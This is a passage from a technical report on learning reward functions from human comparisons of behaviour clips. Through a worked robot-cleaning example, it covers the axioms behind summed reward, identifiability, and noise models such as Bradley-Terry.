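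The judge who scores a segment by the exponential of its summed reward is an example. Suppose the rewards are again 2 for a wipe, 0 for an idle step and −5 for a broken cup, and the judge must choose between three idle steps for certain and a coin toss. Heads gives two wipes and an idle step, which sum to 4, and tails gives two idle steps and a broken cup, which sum to −5. The expected sum is −0.5 for the coin toss and 0 for idling, so a ranking by expected return puts idling first. If the judge ranks lotteries by their average score, the coin toss comes first, with about 27 to idling's 1.

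Expected return ranks policies as a person would only if her preferences over lotteries have more structure. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions that preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. It builds on *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022), and both papers start from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. In what follows, pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

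- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A. The owner may be indifferent between a robot that wipes the left half of the table and one that wipes the right half, but she must have a view.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. If she prefers a wipe to an idle step and an idle step to a broken cup, she prefers a wipe to a broken cup.
- Independence: A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. If she prefers a wipe to an idle step, she also prefers a coin toss between a wipe and a broken cup to a coin toss between an idle step and a broken cup.
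- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is a probability p at which she is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C. With the rewards above, an idle step is exactly as good as a 5/7 chance of a wipe and a 2/7 chance of a broken cup.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that assigns each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh construct u by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Any other outcome has utility p if the person finds it exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. On this scale, a wipe has a utility of 1, a broken cup 0 and an idle step 5/7.

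### From whole trajectories to single steps

The four axioms give each trajectory a utility, but that utility need not be a sum over the trajectory's steps. For example, the owner of the cloth can satisfy all four axioms with utilities of 3 for wipe–rinse, 2 for rinse–wipe, 1 for two wipes and 0 for two rinses.

Bowling and colleagues point out that these axioms already guarantee a kind of reward. The reward for a new step can be the amount by which adding it changes the utility of the history. In general, calculating this reward requires remembering the whole history. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a further axiom.

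Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh first add memorylessness. Suppose a trajectory τ ends in some state, and L and M are lotteries over what happens next. The axiom requires that

τ followed by L ≿ τ followed by M if and only if L ≿ M.

The past must not affect how the person ranks possible futures from the same state. The owner of the cloth violates this if the state leaves out the cloth's condition. After a wipe she prefers a rinse to another wipe, and after a rinse she prefers a wipe to another rinse.

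Memorylessness still does not produce a plain sum. Write x·h for the trajectory that starts with step x and continues with h. The person ranks lotteries over continuations the same way with or without x in front. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries identically can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, so

u(x·h) = r(x) + m(x)u(h), with m(x) > 0.

Each step has a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows. Suppose that after a cup breaks, the owner cares half as much about the rest of the evening, so m(cup) = ½. A broken cup and then a wipe is worth −5 + ½ × 2 = −4, while the reverse order is worth 2 − 5 = −3, so the order of the steps matters even though her preferences are memoryless.

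Additivity removes the multiplier. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be trajectories that end in the same state, L and M lotteries that start there, and N and K any other lotteries. Additivity requires that

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. The past must not affect even the strength of the person's preference between L and M, which the axiom measures against the difference between N and K.

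The owner with the multiplier of ½ fails this test. She has two offers, each of which depends on a coin toss. On heads, the robot takes the same opening step under both offers, then wipes under the first and idles under the second. On tails, it takes an idle step under the first offer and has a 75% chance of wiping under the second. If the opening step is idle, the offers are worth 1 and 0.75, so she takes the first. If the opening step breaks a cup, they are worth −2 and −1.75, so she takes the second.

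With the additivity axiom, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that u(x·h) = r(x) + u(h). They admit that the axiom is hard to interpret and suggest considering one of its consequences instead, which is that if some parts of a trajectory are fixed, a person can choose the best remaining parts while ignoring the fixed ones. They also consider a stronger axiom for tasks such as chess, in which only the final result matters. Under this axiom, the utility of a trajectory is the value of its last state minus the value of its first.

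Bowling and colleagues cover both discounted and undiscounted totals with one axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Each step x has a discount factor γ(x) between 0 and 1, and for all lotteries A and B the person must be indifferent between

[1/(1 + γ(x))] (x·A) + [γ(x)/(1 + γ(x))] B

and

[1/(1 + γ(x))] (x·B) + [γ(x)/(1 + γ(x))] A.

This states, without numerical utilities, that putting x in front of A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(x). A discount factor of 0 means nothing after the step matters, as at the end of an episode.

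Their Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function r and a discount function γ such that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, with

u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x)u(h)

and a utility of 0 for the empty history. "Markov" here means that the reward depends only on the latest step.

The case γ = 1 gives the sum in the 2017 definition. The axiom then requires indifference between

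½(x·A) + ½B and ½(x·B) + ½A.

Suppose a coin toss decides between two histories, and one of them has to start with an extra step. The person must not care which history gets the extra step, even if she much prefers one history to the other. For example, let A be two wipes, with a sum of 4, B a broken cup, with a sum of −5, and x an idle step. The expected sum is −0.5 whether x comes before A or before B, because x doesn't change the sum of either history.

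To derive the sum, let A be any history h and B the empty history, and define r(x) as the utility of the single step x. Taking expected utilities on both sides gives

½u(x·h) + ½ × 0 = ½r(x) + ½u(h),

and multiplying by 2 gives u(x·h) = r(x) + u(h). Applying this to each step in turn turns the utility of a history of k steps into

r(x₁) + r(x₂) + … + r(xₖ).

Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, temporal indifference with γ = 1 is equivalent to additivity. If γ may also exceed 1, temporal indifference is equivalent to memorylessness.

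| Axioms in addition to the first four | Utility of step x followed by history h |
|---|---|
| None | Any number for each whole history |
| Memorylessness | r(x) + m(x)u(h), with m(x) > 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(x) + γ(x)u(h), with γ(x) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity, or temporal indifference with γ = 1 | r(x) + u(h) |

These axioms also show why a sum of rewards requires the pooled-counts condition. Suppose a list of comparisons breaks the condition, and we pick one comparison at random. This gives one lottery over the preferred segments and another over the others. By independence, the person should prefer the first lottery. But both lotteries contain the same number of each kind of step on average, so they have the same expected total reward under any reward function. In the cloth example, a coin toss between two wipes and two rinses contains one wipe and one rinse on average, the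 same as wipe–rinse for certain.

The five axioms are much harder to check than the pooled-counts condition. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds r and γ by sorting histories of one or two steps and then searching for the probabilities at which the person is indifferent. The algorithm needs answers to questions about lotteries, but the people in the 2017 experiments only compared clips of past events. Their answers could therefore contradict a sum of rewards but could not show how they would weigh risks.

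### Goals that violate the axioms

Completeness fails when a person cannot compare two clips. Suppose one clip shows a robot wiping two patches, and another shows a robot staying idle to avoid waking a sleeping cat. The owner may have no idea which she prefers. This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, one more wipe would make her prefer the first clip. If she cannot compare the clips, she may still be unable to after an extra wipe.

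Christiano and colleagues kept the pairs that a person called equally good, with half the weight on each clip, but discarded those that the person could not compare. This was sensible for fitting a reward model. If the two-wipe clip and a three-wipe clip are both incomparable with the idle one, recording these pairs as ties would make all three sums equal, although the owner prefers three wipes to two. But the fitted model still gives every clip a number, so it ranks even the pairs that people could not compare. Discarding these pairs also removes evidence that no single reward function generates the preferences.

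A person's preferences may be incomplete for deeper reasons than hesitation over video clips. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that anyone who writes down a reward function is committed to all five axioms and should ask whether that is appropriate. They cite the philosophical view that values such as happiness and justice may be incomparable, and ask how one would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. If the ordering is incomplete, the pooled-counts condition still determines whether some reward function agrees with every comparison the person does make. To leave the other comparisons undecided, one could keep several reward functions and rank one clip above another only if they all agree. Theories of incomplete likelihood orderings use a different cancellation condition, which *A note on cancellation axioms for comparative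 probability* proves is stronger than Scott's.

Independence fails for goals with a limit on average risk. Suppose the owner wants as many wipes as possible but allows at most one broken cup per ten evenings on average. A careful policy makes four wipes an evening and never breaks a cup. A hasty one makes seven and breaks a cup on one evening in five, which is over the limit, so she prefers the careful policy. Now suppose a coin toss each evening decides whether the robot works at all. The careful policy then averages two wipes an evening. The hasty policy averages 3.5 wipes and one broken cup per ten evenings, which is just within the limit, so she prefers the hasty policy. This reversal violates independence, because the coin toss affects both policies equally. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and show that such goals can also violate continuity. They do not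 regard irrational behaviour as an objection to the hypothesis, because a person may pursue a consistent goal inconsistently.

Continuity fails when one concern takes absolute priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. If that outcome is a broken cup and the owner prefers six wipes to three, she prefers three certain wipes to a lottery between six wipes and a broken cup whenever the probability of breakage is above zero. She prefers the lottery when that probability is exactly zero, so no probability makes her indifferent. Therefore, no finite penalty for a broken cup can express her preferences.

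The owner who puts cups first and counts wipes only to break ties also shows why the pooled-counts condition requires a finite set of segments. Her preferences between equally long segments satisfy the condition at every length, but no single penalty for a broken cup works for all lengths.

Such preferences need a reward with more than one number. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still lead to expected utility, but the utilities are vectors. The person compares these vectors lexicographically, starting with the first entries and moving on to the next only if they are equal. For the cups-first owner, the reward is (−1, 0) for a broken cup, (0, 1) for a wipe and (0, 0) for an idle step. Adding up the rewards in each segment and comparing the totals lexicographically gives her ranking of segments of any length.

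Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's result to sequences of events under memorylessness, and call the resulting decision problems lexicographic Markov decision processes. When there is one kind of infinitely bad outcome, two numbers are enough, one for the probability of avoiding that outcome and one for the expected utility of the rest. They prove that, under assumptions similar to those for ordinary discounted rewards, some policy is best from every starting state and never chooses at random. Neither property is guaranteed for goals with a limit on average risk.

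Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals without any trade-offs may be uncommon. The robot's owner probably does not have such a goal. If every movement of the arm carries some chance of hitting a cup, an owner who gave the cups absolute priority would have to prefer a robot that never moves. The researchers add that a single number may be enough for a particular task in a known, fixed environment.

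### Enlarging the observation

Temporal indifference fails when the value of a step depends on what came before. The standard repair is to include the relevant part of the past in the observation or state, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest, and as Bowling and colleagues suggest for goals that involve risk. In one example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Its score is the average total minus the variance multiplied by a weight. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of exactly 1, which scores higher if the weight is greater than 2. The agent can only do this if its state includes the first number.

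For the robot, the observation needs to show whether the cloth is clean. There are then four kinds of step, and these rewards generate the preferences from the start of this section:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wipe with a clean cloth | 2 |
| Wipe with a dirty cloth | 0 |
| Rinse a dirty cloth | 1 |
| Rinse a clean cloth | 0 |

If the cloth starts clean, wipe–rinse earns 3, two wipes earn 2 and two rinses earn 0. The pools no longer match, because the preferred side contains two clean wipes and two useful rinses, while the other contains a clean wipe, a dirty wipe and two useless rinses.

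Bowling and colleagues distinguish rewards that an agent can calculate from its own observations from rewards supplied by a designer, who may observe more. If only the designer can see the cloth's condition, a suitable reward function still exists, but the robot will receive different rewards for steps that look identical to it. The Atari reward model used a modestly enlarged input of four observations. For rewards that depend on the whole sequence, Christiano and colleagues suggest a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next.

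If the repair is taken to its limit, so that the observation records everything that has happened, requiring a generating reward function rules out only circular preferences. The last step of each segment then occurs in no other segment, so two pools can match only if they contain the same segments equally often. When the ordering is transitive, a list of preferences whose pools match in this way cannot contain a strict preference. Any complete, transitive ordering of finitely many segments therefore has a generating reward function. One such function gives each segment's last step a reward equal to the segment's rank, counted from the worst, and gives every other step a reward of 0.

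Such a reward function is also useless for prediction. With three kinds of step and no memory, a reward function consists of three numbers, and comparing two clips gives information about every other clip that contains the same steps. With a complete memory, there are about 847 billion possible segments of 25 steps, the length of the Atari clips, and each ends in a step that no other segment contains. Comparing two of them gives no information about the rest unless the reward model assumes that similar histories deserve similar rewards.

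Enlarging the observation even slightly can make it harder to test whether a reward function exists. Once the observation shows whether the cloth is clean, every possible ranking of the four two-step segments that start with a clean cloth fits some reward function, so no answer about those four could count against the claim that one exists. With three steps, the claim becomes testable again. Wipe–rinse–rinse and rinse–wipe–rinse both contain one clean wipe, one useful rinse and one useless rinse, so they tie under every reward function based on this observation. An owner who prefers either one needs an observation that records still more of the past.

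## How far comparisons determine the reward function

Even if some reward function generates the owner's preferences, and we know her answer to every comparison of equally long segments, other reward functions may give the same answers. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Ng and Russell observed in 2000 that a reward of zero for every step is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Comparisons usually rule out that reward function, but many others remain.

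### Scale and constant

Adding the same number to every reward changes no comparison of equally long segments, and neither does multiplying every reward by a positive number. If r′(x) = a r(x) + b, with a above 0, the constants cancel:

R′(σ¹) − R′(σ²) = a[R(σ¹) − R(σ²)].

For two trajectories with the same number of steps, doubling the reward for every step or adding 5 to it does not change which trajectory has the higher total. If the robot's rewards are 2 for a wipe, 0 for an idle step and −5 for a broken cup, then rewards of 4, 0 and −10, or of 7, 5 and 0, would give the same comparisons.

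We can therefore choose two of the robot's three numbers freely, as long as a wipe earns more than an idle step. Let an idle step earn 0 and a wipe earn 2, which leaves only the penalty for breaking a cup to find. Let c be the number of wipes that exactly make up for one broken cup. If the penalty is −5, c is 2.5.

### What the length of a clip reveals

The owner's answers narrow c down as the clips get longer.

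| Length | Decisive comparison | Cost of a cup in wipes | Penalty if a wipe earns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 idle beats 1 cup | More than 0 | Below 0 |
| 2 | 2 idle beat 1 wipe, 1 cup | More than 1 | Below −2 |
| 3 | 3 idle beat 2 wipes, 1 cup | More than 2 | Below −4 |
| 4 | 3 wipes, 1 cup beat 4 idle | Between 2 and 3 | Between −6 and −4 |
| 5 or 6 | None | Between 2 and 3 | Between −6 and −4 |
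| 7 | 5 wipes, 2 cups tie with 7 idle | Exactly 2.5 | −5 |

Penalties of −4.2, −5 and −500 all give the same ranking of the 27 segments of length 3. Comparing segments of length 4 rules out −500, but distinguishing −4.2 from −5 requires segments of length 7. At that length, five wipes and two cups earn 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 with a penalty of −4.2 and beat seven idle steps, whereas with a penalty of −5 the two segments tie.

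If one clip has m more wipes and n more broken cups than another, the owner prefers it when m is greater than cn, that is, when c is less than m/n. Two clips of length k can differ in this way only if m + n is at most k. Comparisons at length k therefore show only how c compares with each fraction m/n that meets this condition, which explains the pattern in the table. The fraction 5/2 is first included at length 7.

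A value of 2.52 wipes per cup would be harder to determine. With clips of 25 steps, as in the Atari experiments, the owner's answers would only place c between 2.5 and about 2.57. If c is irrational, no clip length determines it exactly, but sufficiently long clips make the range as narrow as desired. Because the robot's steps can occur in any combination, comparisons at all lengths together determine r up to scale and an additive constant.

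Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that longer segments led to near-optimal policies more often. They randomly generated grid-world tasks, in which an agent moves from square to square, and had a program label pairs of segments by summed reward without error. The segments were between 1 and 20 steps long, and the average rank correlation between length and performance was 0.80. The researchers suspect a trade-off, because a longer segment covers more combinations of events but makes it harder to tell which event decided the label.

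### From ranking clips to ranking policies

Suppose the robot has a fast routine. At each step it wipes with probability 0.70 and otherwise knocks over a cup. Its average reward per step is

0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × (−5) = −0.10

under the original rewards, so it is worse than standing idle. With a penalty of −4.2, the average is

0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × (−4.2) = +0.14,

and the fast routine is better than standing idle. Over an evening of ten steps, its expected return is −1 in one case and +1.4 in the other. Yet the two reward functions agree on every comparison of three-step clips. The fast routine breaks even when a cup costs 7/3 wipes, or about 2.33, and three-step clips show only that the cost is above 2.

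Counting how often the fast routine wins doesn't show whether it has a higher expected return than idling. A three-step clip of the fast routine beats a clip of idling only if it contains three wipes, which happens 34.3% of the time. This figure is the same for both penalties, so a method that counted wins would rank idling first even when the fast routine has the higher expected return. The ranking also depends on clip length, since the fast routine wins 70% of comparisons between single steps and 49% between two-step clips. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) describes a similar case, in which one policy always reaches the same state and another reaches one of two states at random. The second policy has a slightly higher expected return, but the comparisons can favour the first on average.

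A single question about a lottery would determine whether a broken cup offsets 2.5 wipes or 2.1. The owner chooses between a certain idle step and a gamble with a 70% chance of a wipe and a 30% chance of a broken cup. She refuses the gamble if a broken cup offsets 2.5 wipes and accepts it if a broken cup offsets 2.1. Her ranking of clips she has seen in full does not distinguish these two values.

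Knox and colleagues call a model of preferences identifiable if unlimited comparisons, covering every pair of segments of a given length, always lead to a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They prove (Theorem 3.2) that summed reward is not identifiable when the person always prefers the greater sum. In the first of two counterexamples, a safe action earns 0, and a risky action has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Either action ends the task. The person ranks the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss third, whatever the size of the prize, so the comparisons are the same for a prize of 11 as for a prize of 9. But the risky action is better if the prize is 11, when its expected return is 0.5, and the safe action is better if the prize is 9, when the risky action's expected return is −0.5.

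Longer clips help with the robot because one clip can contain both wipes and broken cups, so the owner has to weigh them against each other. They don't help in this counterexample because no clip can contain both the prize and the loss.

The other counterexample involves no chance. An agent can leave a task by a direct exit, which takes one step with a reward of −10, or by a detour, which takes two steps with a reward of −4 each. The detour is better because its total reward is −8. If each of its steps had a reward of −6, the total would be −12 and the direct exit would be better. In both cases, someone who compares single steps ranks the exit last and is indifferent between the two steps of the detour, so the comparisons don't show which route is better. Knox and colleagues show how to lengthen the detour so that the same problem arises for any fixed segment length.

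The same difficulty arises when people compare two language model answers to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always pick the most preferred model from such choices alone. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a rival has slightly better style on two other prompts, with each improvement worth 0.2. The rival wins two of the three comparisons. Each win counts the same, so the data do not show that the medical correction matters more than the two style improvements combined.

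Ambiguity in the reward function does not always matter. Of the two policies from the start of the report, one wipes six patches every evening and breaks nothing, and the other wipes seven and breaks an average of 1.5 cups. Measured in wipes, they are worth 6 and 7 − 1.5c. The careful policy is better whenever c is greater than 2/3, so three-step comparisons are more than enough to rank these two. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) follows the same order in general, first describing all the reward functions that would produce the same comparisons and then examining which guarantees about policies still hold.

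### Episodes of different lengths

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the ranking of policies if all episodes have the same length. In evenings of ten steps, for example, subtracting 3 from each reward lowers every policy's expected return by 30. But the ranking can change if the robot can end the evening early by returning to its charger. The new rewards are −1 for a wipe, −3 for an idle step and −8 for a broken cup, so the robot does best by returning to the charger at once, whereas under the old rewards it would have done best to keep wiping. Comparisons of equally long clips cannot distinguish the two reward functions.

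Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent loses 1 for every step it takes to reach a goal, so the best policy is the shortest route. Adding 2 to each reward makes the agent gain 1 for every step, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal. Inconsistent answers from the person don't help identify the added constant either, because it cancels out of any difference in total reward between equally long segments. They suggest that this may partly explain why experimenters often force all episodes to the same length.

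Some other assumption has to set the constant. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread, noting that their learning problem did not determine the constant. This is convenient for training, but the zero point comes from the average of the agent's rewards, not from anything a person said about stopping.

Knox and colleagues instead set the reward to 0 after an episode ends, and include clips in which the end comes early. The owner might then compare one idle step followed by two steps at the charger with three idle steps. Under the original rewards both sums are 0, so she is indifferent. If 3 is subtracted from the reward for each step before the end, the sums are −3 and −9, so she prefers the clip that ends early. The comparison distinguishes the two reward functions because it is, in effect, between behaviours of different lengths.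 Without such clips, learning from summed reward did worse in tests on 100 random grid-world tasks, and much worse with human answers. The method assumes that people place no value on the time after an episode. Knox and colleagues doubt that this is always true, for example when finishing one task frees the agent to start another.

Comparisons of single-step clips also leave the discount factor unknown. Suppose the robot can do a quick wipe now, worth 2, that will topple a cup four steps later, worth −5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 2 − 3.28 = −1.28, so the robot should not wipe. With a factor of 0.7, the total is 2 − 1.20 = 0.80, so it should. The owner ranks the individual steps the same way in both cases.

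### Choices with noise

So far the owner has never made a mistake or changed her mind. Real people do both, and the 2017 method uses the Bradley-Terry model to allow for it. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 as a way of estimating scores from paired comparisons. For two segments, it gives the probability that the person prefers the first as

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp R(σ¹) / [exp R(σ¹) + exp R(σ²)].

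Dividing the top and bottom by exp R(σ¹) shows that only the difference between the sums matters:

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = 1 / (1 + exp[R(σ²) − R(σ¹)]).

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the probability that one player beats the other.

For example, a clip of three idle steps earns 0, and a clip of two wipes and a broken cup earns −1. Under the model, the owner picks the idle clip with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If the penalty for breaking a cup is 4.2 instead of 5, the second clip earns −0.2, and the probability falls to 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or about 55%. About a hundred repetitions of the comparison would reveal this difference, whereas an owner who never erred would pick the idle clip every time in both cases.

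We can recover the difference in summed reward between two clips from how often the owner chooses one over the other. The difference equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the opposite choice. Suppose the owner prefers one wipe and two idle steps to three idle steps 88.1% of the time. The log-odds are 2, so a wipe is worth 2 more than an idle step. If she prefers three idle steps to two wipes and a cup 73.1% of the time, the log-odds are 1. With idle steps at 0, we have 0 − (2 + 2 + r(cup)) = 1, which gives r(cup) = −5. Three-step clips are now enough to show that the fast routine is worse than idling.

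The model also fixes the scale of the rewards, because doubling them would raise the 73% to 88%. Some versions multiply the difference in summed reward by a constant β, which measures how consistent the person is. In the simulated teachers of Lee and colleagues, answers are random when β is 0 and contain no errors when β is infinite. If β is unknown, the data determine only the product of β and r, which is enough to rank policies of equal length.

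To train the reward model r̂, Christiano and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy loss

loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ(1) log P̂(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ(2) log P̂(σ² ≻ σ¹)].

The sum runs over the recorded comparisons, and P̂ is the probability that the model predicts with r̂. The pair (μ(1), μ(2)) is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if they preferred the second and (½, ½) if they called them equal. An answer adds little to the loss if its predicted probability was high and a lot if it was close to zero. Suppose the owner picks the idle clip over a clip with two wipes and a broken cup in 73.1% of comparisons. The average loss is 0.582 with a penalty of −5 and 0.652 with −4.2, so −5 fits the answers better.

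The plain formula gives some slips almost no probability. Three wipes earn 21 more reward than three broken cups, so the predicted probability of choosing the cups is about one in 1.3 billion. But a contractor who has watched hundreds of clips may press the wrong key. That single answer would add 21 to the loss, and the fitting procedure could reduce the loss by shrinking the difference in reward between a wipe and a broken cup. Christiano and colleagues therefore allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, because the human error rate does not fall to zero however large the difference becomes. This changes the predicted probability from P̂ to 0.05 + 0.9P̂, which is never below 5%, so no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

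Close comparisons reveal the most about the sizes of reward differences. When the owner chooses between a wipe and a broken cup, the plain model predicts that she picks the broken cup about 0.9 times in a thousand if breaking it lowers the reward by 5, and about twice in a thousand if breaking it lowers the reward by 4.2. Telling those rates apart would take thousands of answers, even if she never answered at random. Whitfill and Slocum make a related criticism. People will almost always choose a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with an obvious mistake, and they will choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice about as often, although the second improvement matters far more. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so nobody observes a frequency for that pair. The reward model has to combine evidence from different pairs, which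 is easy for a robot with three kinds of step and harder for answers to unrelated prompts.

### Dependence on the noise model

Noise in a person's comparisons reveals the sizes of reward differences only if the person errs less often as the difference grows and the experimenter knows how quickly the errors decline. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model assumes a particular structure of noise. It also fits rewards to noiseless preferences by linear programming. For the robot's three-step clips, a linear program could return any penalty below −4.

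One of Lee and colleagues' simulated teachers picks the segment with the greater summed reward, then reverses its answer 10% of the time, however large or small the difference. Its errors therefore contain no information about the size of the difference. It would choose three idle steps over two wipes and a cup 90% of the time with either penalty. A researcher who fitted the Bradley-Terry model to that one comparison would infer a difference of about 2.2 in summed reward, but the real difference is 1 with one penalty and 0.2 with the other.

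Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies errors that depend on what people notice. In this model, the log-odds of a choice are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would find after careful thought, β measures how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a bias, such as a liking for a familiar format. If η is zero and β is the same for every comparison, the fitted rewards are simply a rescaled version of the true ones. If β varies, they can be wrong in ways that change which policy is best.

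Suppose the true penalty for breaking a cup is −4.2, and the owner's β is higher when a comparison involves broken glass because it catches her attention. When she compares one wipe and two idle steps with three idle steps, β is 1 and the log-odds are 2. When she compares three idle steps with two wipes and a broken cup, β is 5, so a reward difference of 0.2 produces log-odds of 1. These log-odds are the same as those above, so the fitted penalty is again −5. The fitted reward function therefore ranks the fast routine below idling, although the owner would judge it better on reflection.

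A consistency check can catch some of these errors. If the log-odds are 2 for clip A over clip B and 1 for B over C, the Bradley-Terry model requires them to be 3 for A over C. Xing proves that some set of scores fits the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the robot example, A is the clip with one wipe, B is the idle clip, and C is the clip with two wipes and a cup. If the owner compares A and C at a β of 1, the log-odds are 2.2, and the check fails. If β is about 1.36 for that pair, the log-odds are 3, and the check passes even though the fitted penalty is wrong. A consistent bias can also pass the check. If the owner likes lively clips, each clip's fitted score includes a bonus for movement.

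When the check fails, the Bradley-Terry model still produces scores. In Xing's three-item example, the majority favours the better item in every pair, but the fitted scores rank one item above a better one. More data would not correct this. Xing also proves that choice probabilities cannot separate reward, attention and bias without further assumptions. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models, the inconsistency around loops was greater than sampling error could explain, so no single set of scores fits those votes exactly. Uneven attention would produce this pattern, as would combining votes from people with different tastes.

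Asking people how strongly they prefer one answer to another avoids having to infer this from their errors. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. They report that the amounts were more tightly bunched than the logistic distribution they take the Bradley-Terry model to imply. This is weak evidence against the model, because it describes variation in repeated judgements of the same pair, while the amounts also vary because some pairs differ more than others. In another test, a model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Some advantage was likely, since only the first model was trained on amounts.

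### What each kind of comparison determines

Skalse and colleagues work out how far unlimited data from each source would determine the reward function. Their results assume a known environment and discount factor, and noise that follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a known β. Rewards for steps that can never occur remain unknown in every case.

| What the person compares | What the answers determine |
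|---|---|
| Segments of any length, with noise | The reward of every possible step |
| Segments of any length, without noise | Zero and the order of the rewards, and in some environments their ratios |
| Complete trajectories, with noise | Rewards up to potential shaping |
| Complete trajectories, without noise | At most, rewards up to scale and potential shaping |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories | Rewards up to scale and potential shaping |

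The comparisons in the first row reveal more than the robot's owner could, because they include comparisons with an empty segment. The reward for a single step equals the log-odds of choosing that step over an empty segment, divided by β.

When comparisons are noiseless, how far they determine the reward function depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example at each extreme. In one, an agent can repeatedly choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + γ, the same as taking the second once. This tie fixes the ratio of the rewards, as the tie between five wipes and two cups did for the robot. In the other, the agent earns a positive reward for its first step and nothing afterwards. Any positive reward produces the same order of segments, so the comparisons do not determine its size.

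Potential shaping is a change to the rewards that cancels out over a complete trajectory. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), and a step from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose that, without discounting, the robot earns an extra 1 for taking its cloth off the hook and loses 1 for putting it back. If every evening starts and ends with the cloth on the hook, no evening's total changes. A short segment showing only the robot taking the cloth would earn 1 more than before, so comparisons of segments can reveal the change but comparisons of whole evenings cannot. In Skalse and colleagues' setting, trajectories never end, and the later terms cancel to leave −Φ of the starting state. They require this number to be the same for all starting states, so every trajectory's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies by expected return stays the same.

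The last row of the table is therefore enough to rank every policy in the given environment. Someone whose choices between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has in effect ranked the policies already. Noisy comparisons are also enough under the stated assumptions, but Skalse and colleagues point out that noiseless comparisons are not, because the order of the outcomes does not show which risks are worth taking in a random environment. Answers with errors can therefore be more informative than perfectly reliable ones, if the errors follow the right formula. The researchers warn that many other kinds of noise would not reveal how much better one outcome is than another, and that real people are unlikely to match any assumed model perfectly.

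### Knowing that a reward function exists, and knowing which one

The pooled-counts condition can establish that some reward function generates the owner's preferences between three-step clips. It cannot determine whether the penalty for a cup is −5 or −4.2, because both reward functions generate all of those preferences. Two experimenters could therefore each choose a reward function that meets the definition and reach opposite conclusions about a robot that uses the fast routine. The robot would average −1 per evening, worse than doing nothing, with a penalty of −5, and +1.4 with a penalty of −4.2.

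To score policies, an experimenter needs to know the relative sizes of the differences between rewards and, if episodes vary in length, the zero point of the reward scale. With a synthetic oracle, the experimenter knows both because they chose the reward function. With a human judge, even a complete and perfectly consistent set of comparisons may not determine them, and the experimenter must then infer them from longer clips, choices between lotteries or a tested model of the judge's errors.

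## Whether people's comparisons follow summed reward

The table's owner has followed a reward function so far because the examples gave her one. Real people may rank clips by something other than the task's reward function, which an experimenter would use to score an agent. They may also rank clips in a way that no reward function for single steps could reproduce. Someone who ignores the task's reward function may still be following another one, so evidence that people ignore it does not settle whether some reward function generates their preferences.

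### Judging a clip by its regret

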